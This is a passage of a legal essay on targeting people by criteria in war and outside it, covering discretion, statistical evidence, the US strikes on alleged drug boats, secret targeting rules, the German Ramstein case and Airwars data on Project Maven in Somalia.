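Lieblich gives two reasons for the ban on fettering discretion. It shows respect for the person whose life is at stake, and it produces better decisions in the long run, because nobody can foresee every complication.

The first premise is the weakest. A farmer in Harl did not apply to the enemy army for anything, and many military lawyers would say that war is a contest between forces, not a branch of administration. Even if we accept the comparison, the ban on fettering is less strict than it sounds. Lieblich cites a British case from 1970, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*. The ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items that cost less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost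 about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that an authority could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided it was still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

On that reading, an army may adopt the Harl rule, but somebody must be able to depart from it. The farmer has no chance to offer new information, so the crew must look for it on his behalf and be free to hold their fire. A crew with that freedom would satisfy Lieblich's argument, which is about weapons, not rules. But if the officers who described Lavender are right, the person checking a target could check only for a man's voice, and so had nearly as little discretion as a program.

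One reply is that people do exercise discretion when they design the rule. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, make this point about the people who program and deploy autonomous weapons. Lieblich answers that they exercise it at the wrong time. He also argues that if the commander cannot predict what the weapon will do, launching it is not an exercise of discretion over the eventual strike. But a weapon whose behavior the commander can predict exactly is, he says, too simple to meet the law's complex standards.

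The dilemma applies to a busy road but not to a Harpy searching for radars in an empty desert, where the law may require only that the weapon be simple and predictable. Lieblich responds that such places are rare in modern war, and that even enemy soldiers may be owed some discretion, since they may be wounded or easy to capture. He concedes that a general duty to capture soldiers instead of killing them may not be law yet.

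Another reply is that soldiers do not behave like administrators either. The philosopher Joseph Raz explained that an order is meant to make the person who receives it stop weighing the reasons for and against. Soldiers have to refuse only orders that are manifestly unlawful. If lawyers have cleared every order beforehand, soldiers may have even less to weigh, and they seem to differ less from machines than Lieblich and Benvenisti suppose.

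The little individual judgment that remains under a general rule can still matter a great deal. On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police had orders to shoot anyone who was outdoors after a five o'clock curfew in a group of Arab villages. That criterion was easy to apply. At Kafr Qasim, the police killed nearly fifty people who came home late from work and had not heard about the curfew. In neighbouring villages, latecomers survived because some commanders with the same order saw who was coming up the road and would not apply it, probably without any weighing that an administrative lawyer would recognise. An Israeli court later held that the order was manifestly unlawful.

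The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. A soldier may spare a lawful target out of pity, or because killing him seems pointless. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base their argument in *Programmed to Obey* on this freedom to refrain. They argue that an autonomous weapon would use force to the full extent the law allows, so this restraint would be lost even if the weapon obeyed the law better than people do.

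A headquarters could respond by writing restraint into the rule, as the Obama administration did when it required near certainty that no civilians would die. But it can include only the reasons for restraint it has thought of. The freedom to refrain also has a drawback, since a crew may spare a man out of pity because he looks like them. On balance, the argument supports letting the people who apply a rule stop a strike but not start one that the rule excludes. The people in Kafr Qasim needed that discretion, and it does an army little harm unless a target gets away.

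### People like this and this person

Suppose nine in ten people who match a rule are fighters. It remains unclear whether that figure is evidence about the particular man being considered as a target. Courts face a similar problem, which lawyers call naked statistical evidence.

In an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid and the rest climbed the fence. The organiser sues one spectator for the price of a ticket, with no other evidence. This spectator is slightly more likely than not to have climbed the fence, and a civil court normally requires no more than that. Yet almost nobody thinks the organiser should win, and a verdict for the organiser would still seem wrong if 900 people had climbed the fence.

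One explanation is that the evidence would be the same whether or not this man had paid. A witness who says he climbed the fence might also be wrong one time in ten, but that account depends on what he did. Another explanation is that people have less incentive to buy a ticket if the organiser can win against anyone in the crowd, because a ticket would not protect them.

An attack differs from a trial in ways that favour the use of statistics. The crew are not blaming the man for anything, so the unfairness of holding him responsible for what others did matters less. Other soldiers may die if the crew hold their fire, whereas the organiser loses only the price of a ticket if a court dismisses the claim. The law also does not require proof of guilt. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo before Milošević, the Yugoslavia tribunal said that prosecutors had to show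 that a reasonable person could not have believed that the individual attacked was a combatant. This is the test for convicting an attacker of a crime, so it is less strict on attackers than the duty to verify.

But the tribunal's list of relevant facts mostly concerns the particular victim: clothing, apparent activity, distance from the front line, and how well the attacker could see. The useful test from the rodeo example is whether the evidence would probably have been different if this person had been a civilian. A drone's view of a launcher passes, because a lorry carrying pipes would usually have looked different. A uniform also passes, but being a man of military age does not.

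Meeting the criteria does not make the evidence strong enough, since half the lorries that matched in April belonged to farmers. Traffic statistics are the only way to know how strong the evidence from a sighting is, so a force that refused to use them would be deceiving itself about its evidence.

Two cases with the same percentage show what the distinction adds. In one, a drone sees a man run from a pit where a mortar has just fired, and nine in ten people seen doing that have turned out to be fighters. In the other, nine in ten of the men in a village belong to an armed group, and a man is walking down the lane. The law has reason to treat the two men differently, even though a single strike carries the same risk of killing a civilian in both cases. A rule that allows the second strike allows an attack on every man in the village, including those who have stayed out of the war, and none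 of them can do anything to avoid it. Under a rule that allows only the first strike, a civilian can usually stay safe by keeping away from mortars.

The duty to verify also makes the puzzle less pressing in war than in court. A judge has to decide on the evidence the parties bring, but the crew can often follow the man in the lane for another hour to find out where he is going. If they can, they have to do so despite the 90 per cent figure. They need to rely on the figure alone only when they can learn nothing more in time, and even then a general figure about his neighbours is a poor basis for believing that he is a fighter.

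A score like those reported in Gaza can be based on both kinds of evidence. Regular calls to a rocket unit's commander are evidence about the man who made them, but a shared chat group and a new phone would look much the same if he were the plumber whose flat was bombed. An analyst who sees only a score of 85 cannot tell which of these produced it without opening the file.

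## Killing by criteria outside armed conflict

Suppose an analyst finds proof that a man belongs to a rocket unit. In a war, that would usually make him a lawful target, even while asleep. Where there is no armed conflict, international humanitarian law does not apply, and the same proof justifies at most an arrest. Human rights law, which applies in peace as well as war, allows a state to kill someone deliberately only when nothing less will protect life from an imminent threat.

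Outside armed conflict, the lawfulness of killing a person depends on what that person is about to do and whether anyone can stop it some other way. Even a program that identified members of armed groups without a single mistake would establish only their membership, which is not enough to make killing them lawful.

### What must be true before a state may kill

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that the United States ratified in 1992, forbids states to take life "arbitrarily". The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interpreted this in its General Comment 36 of 2018 to mean that police and soldiers may kill intentionally only if it is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. Force must be a last resort and directed only at the attacker. General comments do not bind states, but courts and governments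 give them considerable weight.

The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, adopted in 1990, let police fire in somewhat more situations, such as to arrest a dangerous person who resists. But they allow intentional lethal use of firearms only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life", and officers should normally give a warning first. The principles also cover soldiers who exercise police powers.

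The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar test to real operations. In March 1988, British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, in Gibraltar. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had planted a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. But none of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the car they had parked held no bomb. Spanish police later found their explosives in another car.

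In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers who shot three IRA suspects in Gibraltar honestly believed they had to fire. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life. The authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar instead of arresting them at the border, and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The killings were unlawful even though any rule for identifying IRA bombers would have correctly identified all three suspects.

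*Nachova v Bulgaria* (2005) concerned two conscripts, jailed for repeated absence without leave, who had run away from a building site. A military police officer shot both with an automatic rifle as they fled, unarmed. The regulations allowed military police to fire at any member of the armed forces who did not surrender at once after a spoken warning and a warning shot, whether or not he was dangerous. The court held that police may not shoot a person they know to be harmless and do not suspect of a violent offence, even if he would otherwise escape. It found that the regulations were fundamentally deficient and were themselves part of the violation.

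Criteria still have many uses short of killing. Suppose the war in Harl is over and the police want to catch smugglers moving leftover rockets. They could use the army's old rule, with all its errors, to decide which lorries to stop. In April, half the matches would be farmers, who would each be delayed by ten minutes. The police could also use the rule to decide where to send a drone, subject to surveillance law. Their headquarters could write rules about when officers must *not* fire. It could even prepare an order to shoot any driver about to ram a crowd, but the officer at the roadside would still have to judge whether a particular driver was about to do so and whether a barrier would stop the lorry.

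### Arguments for a wider power to kill

Some American lawyers, notably the law professor Kenneth Anderson, have argued that self-defence against a non-state group by itself gives a state authority to kill, whether or not there is an armed conflict. The argument is strongest where no police force can reach the people planning an attack, because it may be too late to stop them once they set off.

Heller, writing about Pakistan, gives the usual answer to the self-defence argument: self-defence may justify crossing a border but not killing a particular person there. The UN's International Law Commission wrote in its 2001 commentary on state responsibility that self-defence does not excuse breaches of human rights that states may never suspend, and the right to life is one of these. If someone is on the way to blow up an embassy and nobody can intercept them, human rights law already permits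 killing them. The self-defence argument would therefore justify additional killings only where the threat is not imminent or capture is possible, and it is hardest to accept in those cases.

A second argument is that an armed conflict follows its participants wherever they go. IHL treaties do not set geographic limits on the battlefield, and it would be odd if a commander who was a lawful target became immune by travelling to a quiet city across the border. Many lawyers accept this argument where fighting spills into a neighbouring state. The ICRC has resisted extending it to countries that are not involved in the war, because any apartment block where a fighter stayed could then become a target area. Even if the argument is right, it applies only to people who are already part of an armed conflict.

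The United States has also long maintained that the covenant does not bind it abroad, since Article 2 refers to people within a state's territory *and* subject to its jurisdiction. That is a natural reading of the words, but the Human Rights Committee rejects it, as did the International Court of Justice in 2004. General Comment 36 extends the duty to anyone whose right to life a state's activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way, which includes the target of a missile strike.

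The European Court has been less consistent. In 2001 it refused to hear a case brought by relatives of people killed in the RTS bombing in Belgrade, because an air strike did not bring the victims within the jurisdiction of the NATO states. In 2010 it held that French sailors had brought a ship's crew within French jurisdiction by seizing the ship, which was suspected of carrying drugs, far out in the Atlantic. Together, those decisions would mean that a navy has greater obligations to a smuggler if it captures him than if it kills him in a strike on his boat. The court has since moved some way from that position. In 2021 it held Russia responsible for the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London. In any case, the American objection concerns only the treaty. Customary law also bans arbitrary killing, and it has no such clause about territory.

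### The strikes on alleged drug boats

On 2 September 2025, US forces bombed a small boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people. By early December 2026, The Hill had counted at least 74 such strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, according to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). A strike on 5 December killed two people and brought the death toll to at least 248, by AP's count in *US military kills 2 in strike on drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). Other news organisations' totals are slightly higher.

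The Trump administration has told Congress that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that those killed were "unlawful combatants". According to CBS News, the White House argues that smuggled drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year and therefore constitute an armed attack.

The legal approval seems to have come in stages, with Justice Department lawyers first approving a kind of strike and the Pentagon then writing the rules for choosing boats. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its authoritative legal advice, wrote an opinion dated 5 September 2025, according to *Kaine, Colleagues Demand Trump Administration Declassify and Release DOJ Legal Memo*, from Sen. Tim Kaine's office. That was three days after the first strike, though lawyers may have given the same advice orally beforehand. In a later letter, included in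 his office's *Kaine Presses President on Military Strikes in Caribbean and Pacific*, Kaine says that the opinion supported strikes only under "specific factual conditions" and that a Pentagon order in October set out targeting criteria. The opinion and the order are both classified.

Officials have described those rules only in outline. At a Senate hearing on 2 June 2026, transcribed in Rev's *State Department Senate Budget Hearing*, Kaine said there were three elements and that the presence of narcotics was not one of them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio would not discuss specifics, but said the criteria drew on more than one source, the targets had to have "true links", and the military had called off strikes when a boat did not meet the criteria or raised doubts. Senator Rand Paul said that weapons aboard were not a criterion either, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in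 a lawsuit by relatives of two of the dead.

Briceño (2026), in *Fact-check*, also quotes Rubio as saying that every strike has "a legal officer on the deck" who decides whether it is lawful. If so, a lawyer considers each boat individually, which is more than IHL requires. But a lawyer who only checks a boat against the three elements can approve the strike without anyone establishing whether the boat carries drugs or weapons.

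Blackburn notes in *They are murder victims*, a CNN report, that military officials do not always know the identities of everyone aboard the boats they strike. Officials told the Pentagon's inspector general that they could not publicly disclose what determines whether the military destroys a boat or the Coast Guard intercepts it. A later investigation by Latin American journalists and Airwars identified 20 of the dead, many of them day labourers, according to NOTUS.

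Kaine said in June that he was not claiming the strikes he had reviewed failed the Pentagon's criteria. In August, after seeing more, he wrote to the president that the attacks went far beyond the legal opinion and had probably killed people with no part in trafficking. The White House replied that all the strikes had targeted "designated narcoterrorists". Both of Kaine's statements can be true if the Pentagon's criteria are looser than the conditions in the opinion.

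### Under human rights law

Based on what officials have described, the strikes fail the human rights test. A man steering a boat loaded with cocaine is not an imminent threat to life in any ordinary sense, even though the drugs may contribute to deaths weeks later, after several sales. The AP points out that fentanyl, which causes most American drug deaths, usually comes overland from Mexico.

Killing was also often avoidable. Coast guards routinely stop and search such boats. By September 2026, US forces had sunk five alleged refuelling boats after taking the crews off, according to Madison365's *A timeline of US strikes on boats*. Speedboats are harder to catch than refuelling boats, and some would escape, but *Nachova* rules out killing a harmless suspect merely because he would otherwise get away.

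The method also changes the consequences of a mistake. According to the complaint, the Coast Guard has acknowledged that many boats it searches off Venezuela on suspicion of smuggling carry no contraband. Suppose that one in five boats matching a given set of criteria carries none. If the Coast Guard boarded 75 matching boats, it would delay 15 innocent crews, whereas if the military bombed all 75, it would kill those crews and probably sink the evidence that they were innocent.

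Secret evidence could change the legal conclusion about a particular strike, for example if it showed that the crew had been about to fire on another vessel. The families' lawyers say that even the government has not claimed its strikes meet this standard.

### Under the law of war

Critics of the war on al-Qaeda objected that an armed conflict requires sustained fighting with an organised group. That objection is much stronger for drug cartels. The administration can fairly say that some cartels have commanders, military weapons and a record of fighting the Mexican army, but none has fought American forces in sustained clashes. Selling drugs to willing buyers is a crime, not armed violence, however many people it kills. The strikes themselves are violent enough, but almost all the violence has come from one side. Calling a cartel a terrorist organisation has consequences in American law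 but does not create an armed conflict.

If there were such a conflict, the boats and the people in them would still need separate assessments:

| What the military knows | Human rights law | IHL, if there were an armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A fast boat is on a known smuggling route | Grounds to follow or stop it | No ground for attack |
| The boat is carrying cocaine | Grounds to board it and arrest the crew | The boat is a target at most on the American "war-sustaining" view; smuggling does not by itself make the crew targets |
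| A man aboard belongs to a listed cartel | Grounds to arrest him | He is a target only if the cartel is an organised armed group in the conflict and, for the ICRC, only if he has a continuous combat function |
| A man aboard is about to fire on a coastguard crew | Lethal force if nothing less will stop him | He is a target if he is doing so as part of the conflict |

Southern Command, which runs the campaign, cited the first two grounds for the 5 December strike, an established smuggling route and "confirmed intelligence" of trafficking. Neither makes a crew member a lawful target. Even the coalition that bombed Islamic State's oil tanker trucks treated the drivers as civilians.

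The three classified elements may be stricter than these public statements. Much depends on what counts as a "true link" and whether the military needs one for everyone aboard or only for the boat. If a link to one person is enough, the criteria resemble consorting with known militants, a signature Heller considers inadequate. Better evidence of links could strengthen the case under IHL, but would make no difference under human rights law unless it also revealed an imminent threat to life.

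The second attack on 2 September was unlawful under both bodies of law. Harrison (2026) reports in *The Boat Strikes Aren't Part of a War. They're Murder* that lawmakers who saw the footage described two survivors clinging to the wreckage in clear distress before the military struck again. IHL protects the shipwrecked as long as they do not fight, and the two survivors threatened nobody's life. Senator Roger Wicker, then chairman of the armed services committee, said in December 2025 that he had seen no evidence of war crimes.

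### Objections, lawsuits and votes

NationofChange's *White House defense of Trump boat killings raises alarm over war powers* (2025) cites an NBC report that Paul Meagher, the senior lawyer at Southern Command, warned in August 2025, before the first strike, that the attacks could expose service members to liability for "extrajudicial killing". After the second attack, a working group of former military lawyers said that the military had a duty to rescue the survivors and that targeting them was a war crime, murder or both.

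UN human rights experts, including Ben Saul, the special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, said in September 2025 that international law does not let governments simply murder alleged traffickers. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for an end to the U.S. strikes in October. Legal experts at a CNAS event in December found no adequate justification for the strikes under domestic, military or international law, according to Defense One's *Legal experts fail to see justification for continued U.S. military strikes* (2025). Harrison objects even to calling the strikes war crimes, because debating whether they are war crimes assumes there is a war.

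Congress has not stopped the campaign. Two Senate resolutions, one on the boat strikes and the other on hostilities with Venezuela, failed in the autumn of 2025 for lack of Republican votes, according to Kaine's office. The Pentagon's watchdog announced in May 2026 that it would examine whether the military had followed its targeting framework. The review could reveal departures from the framework, but a strike that followed it could still be unlawful.

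The relatives' lawsuit, filed in Massachusetts in January 2026, concerns Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two Trinidadians whose families believe they were among six people killed on 14 October 2025. The families say the men had been fishing and working on farms in Venezuela and were getting a lift home. Trinidad's government has said it has no information linking either man to crime. The relatives now rely on a federal statute that allows compensation for wrongful deaths on the high seas, and they argue in their amended complaint that the killings were wrongful whether or not there was an armed conflict.

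In June the U.S. government asked the court to dismiss the original complaint. Its *United States' Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026) argues that the families sued in the wrong place, lack standing, and could not rely on a second statute, which they have since dropped. As The Center Square reported, the motion does not address whether the killings were lawful. In early December, Dominican Republic Post's *More Than A Year Of U.S. Boat Strikes* (2026) reported that the families' allegations still awaited a court's decision. It also reported a suit by 16 Ecuadorian fishermen, who say that an American attack destroyed their boat in March 2026 after Ecuadorian inspectors had found no drugs on it. The Pentagon and Southern Command have denied involvement in the incidents with Ecuadorian fishing boats.

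## Secret criteria and what outsiders can check

The Pentagon keeps secret the three elements that made a boat a target, so relatives of the men killed on the boats can dispute what the men were doing at sea but not the elements themselves. Outsiders can often assess lawyers' approval of a single target by finding out who or what the missile hit. Approval of a criterion is harder to assess, because much of the legal judgment lies in the criterion's wording, which is difficult to reconstruct from wreckage.

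### What the United States has released

The public can read three sets of American rules for strikes outside conventional war zones. Each is partly redacted, and the government released each only after somebody sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

| Rules | Signed | Released | Who sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's guidance | May 2013 | August 2016 | The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) |
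| Trump's rules | October 2017 | Spring 2021 | The New York Times and the ACLU |
| Biden's rules | October 2022 | Mid-2023 | The New York Times |
| Hegseth's directive | February 2025 | Known through press reports | – |

The public could read the 2017 rules only after the president who signed them had left office. The rules normally required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, but they allowed exceptions. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the secret plans for particular countries had often required only reasonable certainty that adult civilian men would not be harmed. Someone who had read only the general rules would therefore have underestimated the risk to these men.

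The best-known disclosure case, *New York Times v. Department of Justice*, was about legal reasoning. The newspaper and the ACLU wanted the department's opinions on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda who died in a drone strike in Yemen in 2011. In January 2013 a judge in New York ruled that the government could withhold them, but noted the "Alice-in-Wonderland nature" of that result. An appeals court reversed her ruling in April 2014. It held that the government had lost the right to keep the reasoning secret because officials had defended it in speeches and a published summary. The government released the main opinion that June, with much of the factual basis blacked out.

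The opinion's release gave outsiders useful but limited information. It concerned a named man, so it showed how lawyers had assessed an individual but not how they would assess a pattern of behavior. The ruling also gives officials a reason to say less, because publicly explaining their legal position can waive their right to keep such opinions secret. In 2015 the same court let the government withhold other opinions on targeted killing.

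Outsiders depend on leaks and brief official replies to learn about the rules now in force. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. According to *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026), the known total of at least 207 strikes between January 2025 and July 2026 may be too low because the command's press releases are incomplete. The Biden administration carried out 48 strikes in Somalia in four years.

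In an earlier dispute over Somalia, secrecy left outsiders unable to tell whether a targeting rule was unlawful or a retired general had misdescribed it. Donald Bolduc, who had led American special operations forces in Africa, told researchers for Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) that forces could attack any military-aged man seen with known members of the armed group al-Shabaab in certain areas. That would be one of the signatures Heller considers inadequate. Africa Command said Bolduc had not summarised the standards accurately but, as The Intercept (2019) reported, would not give the accurate version, citing operational security.

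Hina Shamsi of the ACLU told the US Senate in 2022 that the legal justifications for such strikes were "vague and ever-shifting". Secrecy makes that accusation hard to prove or rebut.

Israel describes its procedures in public but has not published them. In its statement on its data tools, the IDF writes that a standard operating procedure binds all its intelligence officers. The procedure defines objects that may lawfully be attacked in nearly the words of AP I, and lawful human targets as members of organised armed groups or direct participants in hostilities. It also sets requirements for when and how an analyst may designate someone as a target, but the IDF does not say what they are, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, how many intercepted calls are enough to classify someone as a member. The American texts are more useful because, even with gaps, they show who approves what and how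 certain that person must be.

### What courts have done

On 29 August 2012, an American drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed a Muslim cleric, a policeman and three suspected members of al-Qaeda. The cleric's family sued in the United States. A court in Washington dismissed the case in February 2016 as a political question, without examining whether the strike was lawful. A German court later noted this in oral reasons posted by the Bundesvereinigung Opfer der NS-Militärjustiz, a victims' association. The appeals court agreed with the dismissal in 2017. One of its judges, Janice Rogers Brown, accepted that courts could not hear such cases but called congressional oversight "a joke".

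The family also sued Germany. American drone pilots sit in the United States, and because of the curvature of the earth, their signals cannot reach the Middle East through a single satellite, so the signals pass through a relay station at Ramstein, an American air base in western Germany. In 2010 and 2011, the US military told the German defence ministry about the planned station, and the ministry raised no objection. The claimants, who live in Khashamer, argued that by allowing this use of the base, Germany was failing in its constitutional duty to protect their lives.

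They won in part in 2019. The higher administrative court in Münster ordered Germany to assure itself that the general practice of American drone operations in their region complied with international law, according to the translation in the ICRC's *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*. This came close to ordering Germany to check the criteria, which, as an ally, it could at least ask to see. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ruling in 2020, and two of the cleric's nephews took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court.

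That court ruled against them on 15 July 2025, but it accepted more of their argument than the result suggests. Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), a commentary for law students, quotes the main passages. The court held that Germany can owe a duty to protect foreigners living abroad, even from another state, if two conditions are met:

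1. The danger has a sufficient link to German public authority, which requires a specific contribution of some weight.
2. There is a serious danger that the other state will *systematically* violate the rules of IHL or human rights law that protect life.

The relay station appeared to meet the first condition, since it had been built partly to carry out these missions and the German government knew about it, but the claim failed on the second. *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (Frau and Brunner, 2026) explains that international judgments or reports by human rights organisations can provide weighty evidence of a systematic problem, but that individual violations are not enough.

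The judges then considered the American view that every formal or functional member of an armed group is a lawful target because members share the group's hostile intent. They asked only whether this view was *vertretbar* (tenable) and found that it was, leaving the long-running dispute with the ICRC unsettled. The German government had reached the same conclusion, and the court gives considerable weight to the government's legal views on foreign affairs so long as they are themselves tenable.

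A claimant therefore has to show that no reasonable lawyer could defend the criterion, or could defend Berlin's acceptance of it. Critics think this defers too much to the government. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) argues that the court missed a chance to strengthen the new duty by letting judges fully review the government's reading of international law. In February 2026 the court relied on the Ramstein test when it declined to hear a complaint about German arms exports to Israel. Völkerrechtsblog regards that as another missed opportunity.

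The word "systematically" suits criteria well, because a bad rule leads to the same mistake each time it is applied. But the court's passages on American criteria address which classes of people a force may attack. The nephews could have conceded that every member of al-Qaeda was a target and still objected that being seen with a member is weak evidence of being one. To show that the United States systematically relied on such evidence, they would have needed the patterns and the guidance for applying them. Under this test, a state that publishes nothing is therefore harder to challenge than one that publishes a bad rule.

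### What can be inferred from results

Outsiders can count the deaths from strikes even when they cannot see the targeting criteria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study Airwars published in November 2026, compares strikes attributed to US forces in Somalia in the two years on either side of December 2017, when Project Maven's computer vision reportedly arrived there. The figures below, apart from the deaths per strike, come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

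| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the increase in strikes and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, since it was meant to find more targets faster. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine in 64 to a little over thirty in 153, a difference small enough that chance could easily explain it.

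Much else changed at about the same time:

- In March 2017, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed the near-certainty rule there. The Intercept (2020) found that the White House would neither confirm nor deny this.
- Officers lower down the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.
- Somali forces had become better at gathering information that led to new targets. This was Africa Command's own explanation for the increase, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019).
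- The record-keeping changed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019.

The rules changed nine months before Maven, so the "before" period in the comparison mixes strikes under the strict rule with strikes under the looser one. To separate the software's effect from the policy's, a researcher would need to know which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon keeps that classified.

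Shabibi is careful to conclude only that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm. That is correct and a fair answer to people who claim that AI has made targeting more precise. But the same data also contain no good evidence that the software increased harm. The headline of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is true about the timing but can lead readers to infer that AI caused the rise.

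Even a perfect casualty count could not settle whether a targeting criterion was lawful. Amnesty reported that an American strike on 12 November 2017 killed three Somali men who had gone to irrigate their fields. If the report is correct, the criterion may have allowed attacks on men like them, the crew may have misapplied a sound criterion, or an informant may have lied. The deaths alone would not show which of these happened or what the attackers knew beforehand.

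A bad criterion can also produce good results for a while. Suppose two armies each destroy nine launchers and one lorry carrying pipes in the Harl valley in February. One checks every lorry as carefully as it can. The other fires at anything long under a tarpaulin, and is lucky that few farmers are on the road. Nobody could tell from the wreckage which army was which until April, when more farmers would be driving.

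Outsiders can learn much more from the results of strikes when a government has published its standard. If officials are nearly certain before each strike that no civilian will be harmed, civilian harm should be very rare, and the Somali figure of one strike in seven is not rare. Critics can use that figure to put a precise question to the Pentagon, but it does not prove that anyone broke the rule, because part of the earlier period fell after March 2017 and strikes in defence of troops did not have to meet the standard.

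### What secrecy protects

Publishing a targeting criterion lets an enemy adapt to it sooner than if they had to infer it from past strikes. Publishing it can also expose sources. A rule that counts calls to a particular phone reveals that someone is monitoring that phone, and if an informant supplied the number, the informant may be killed.

Both arguments are sound for the features but much weaker for the class. Knowing that the United States claims the right to attack every member of al-Shabaab does not help a fighter hide. A critic quoted in The Nation's *Death From Above* made this distinction, asking only whom the military "broadly" considers a legitimate target. The critic also said that the military now classifies policies that had been public a few years earlier.

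Whether to publish the standard of certainty is a harder question, because a commander who knows that drone operators hold fire near civilians can surround himself with civilians. But an enemy who watches where the missiles fall will probably work out the standard anyway. The United States has released its standards three times with other details redacted, so its officials evidently thought they could publish the standards without revealing the rest.

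### Checking without full publication

Some people are allowed to read the criteria but not to publish them. Senator Kaine, who has read the classified opinion on the boat strikes, could tell voters that the attacks went beyond it but not what the criteria were, so voters have to trust either him or the White House.

Judges could do similar work. Since 2008 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly sits in secret, has reviewed the procedures by which American agencies choose foreigners abroad for surveillance. It approves the procedures each year but doesn't approve individual targets. The government has released redacted versions of the procedures. So a court can review criteria without revealing them. But a yearly review of targeting criteria would be too slow on its own, because nobody can undo a strike, whereas analysts can drop a wrongly chosen phone from their list.

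An army could help outsiders check its criteria by publishing its recorded error rates, with little risk. In Harl, it could report that half its matches in April were wrong without revealing what it had mistaken for launchers. As with signature strikes and score thresholds, outsiders could learn little from the figure without independent evidence and a breakdown by month and threshold.

In *Targeted Killings*, Israel's Supreme Court required an independent investigation after an attack on a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities. The investigation must cover the circumstances of the attack and how precisely the army identified the target. If the attack was based on a criterion, the investigator would need a log of which version of the rule was in force, what the target matched, what the threshold was that day, and what the reviewer saw.

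A case from Syria shows why the log matters. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but without the log, outsiders cannot find out why anyone thought the men in it were fighters.

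Congress can demand such records. An annual report that Congress requires led the Pentagon to accept that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell from a death toll alone how planners classified the target or weighed the harm.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Officials tend to answer broad questions in general terms. When senators raised the subject in the spring, Hegseth replied, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," as CNN reported. He did not say what criteria those humans use. Legislators would learn more about the criteria by asking who may change a threshold, whether a lawyer hears about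 the change, when somebody last measured the error rate, and what rate would make the military stop using the rule. Officials could answer all of these questions in public without describing any of the features the criteria rely on.

Some legislators want to do more than ask questions. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive could then cover software that proposes targets but leaves the firing to people, which the UN talks on autonomous weapons largely exclude. A statute is also harder to discard than a policy. The Trump administration wanted to close the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, but an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine,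 in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that Congress would have to change the law first.
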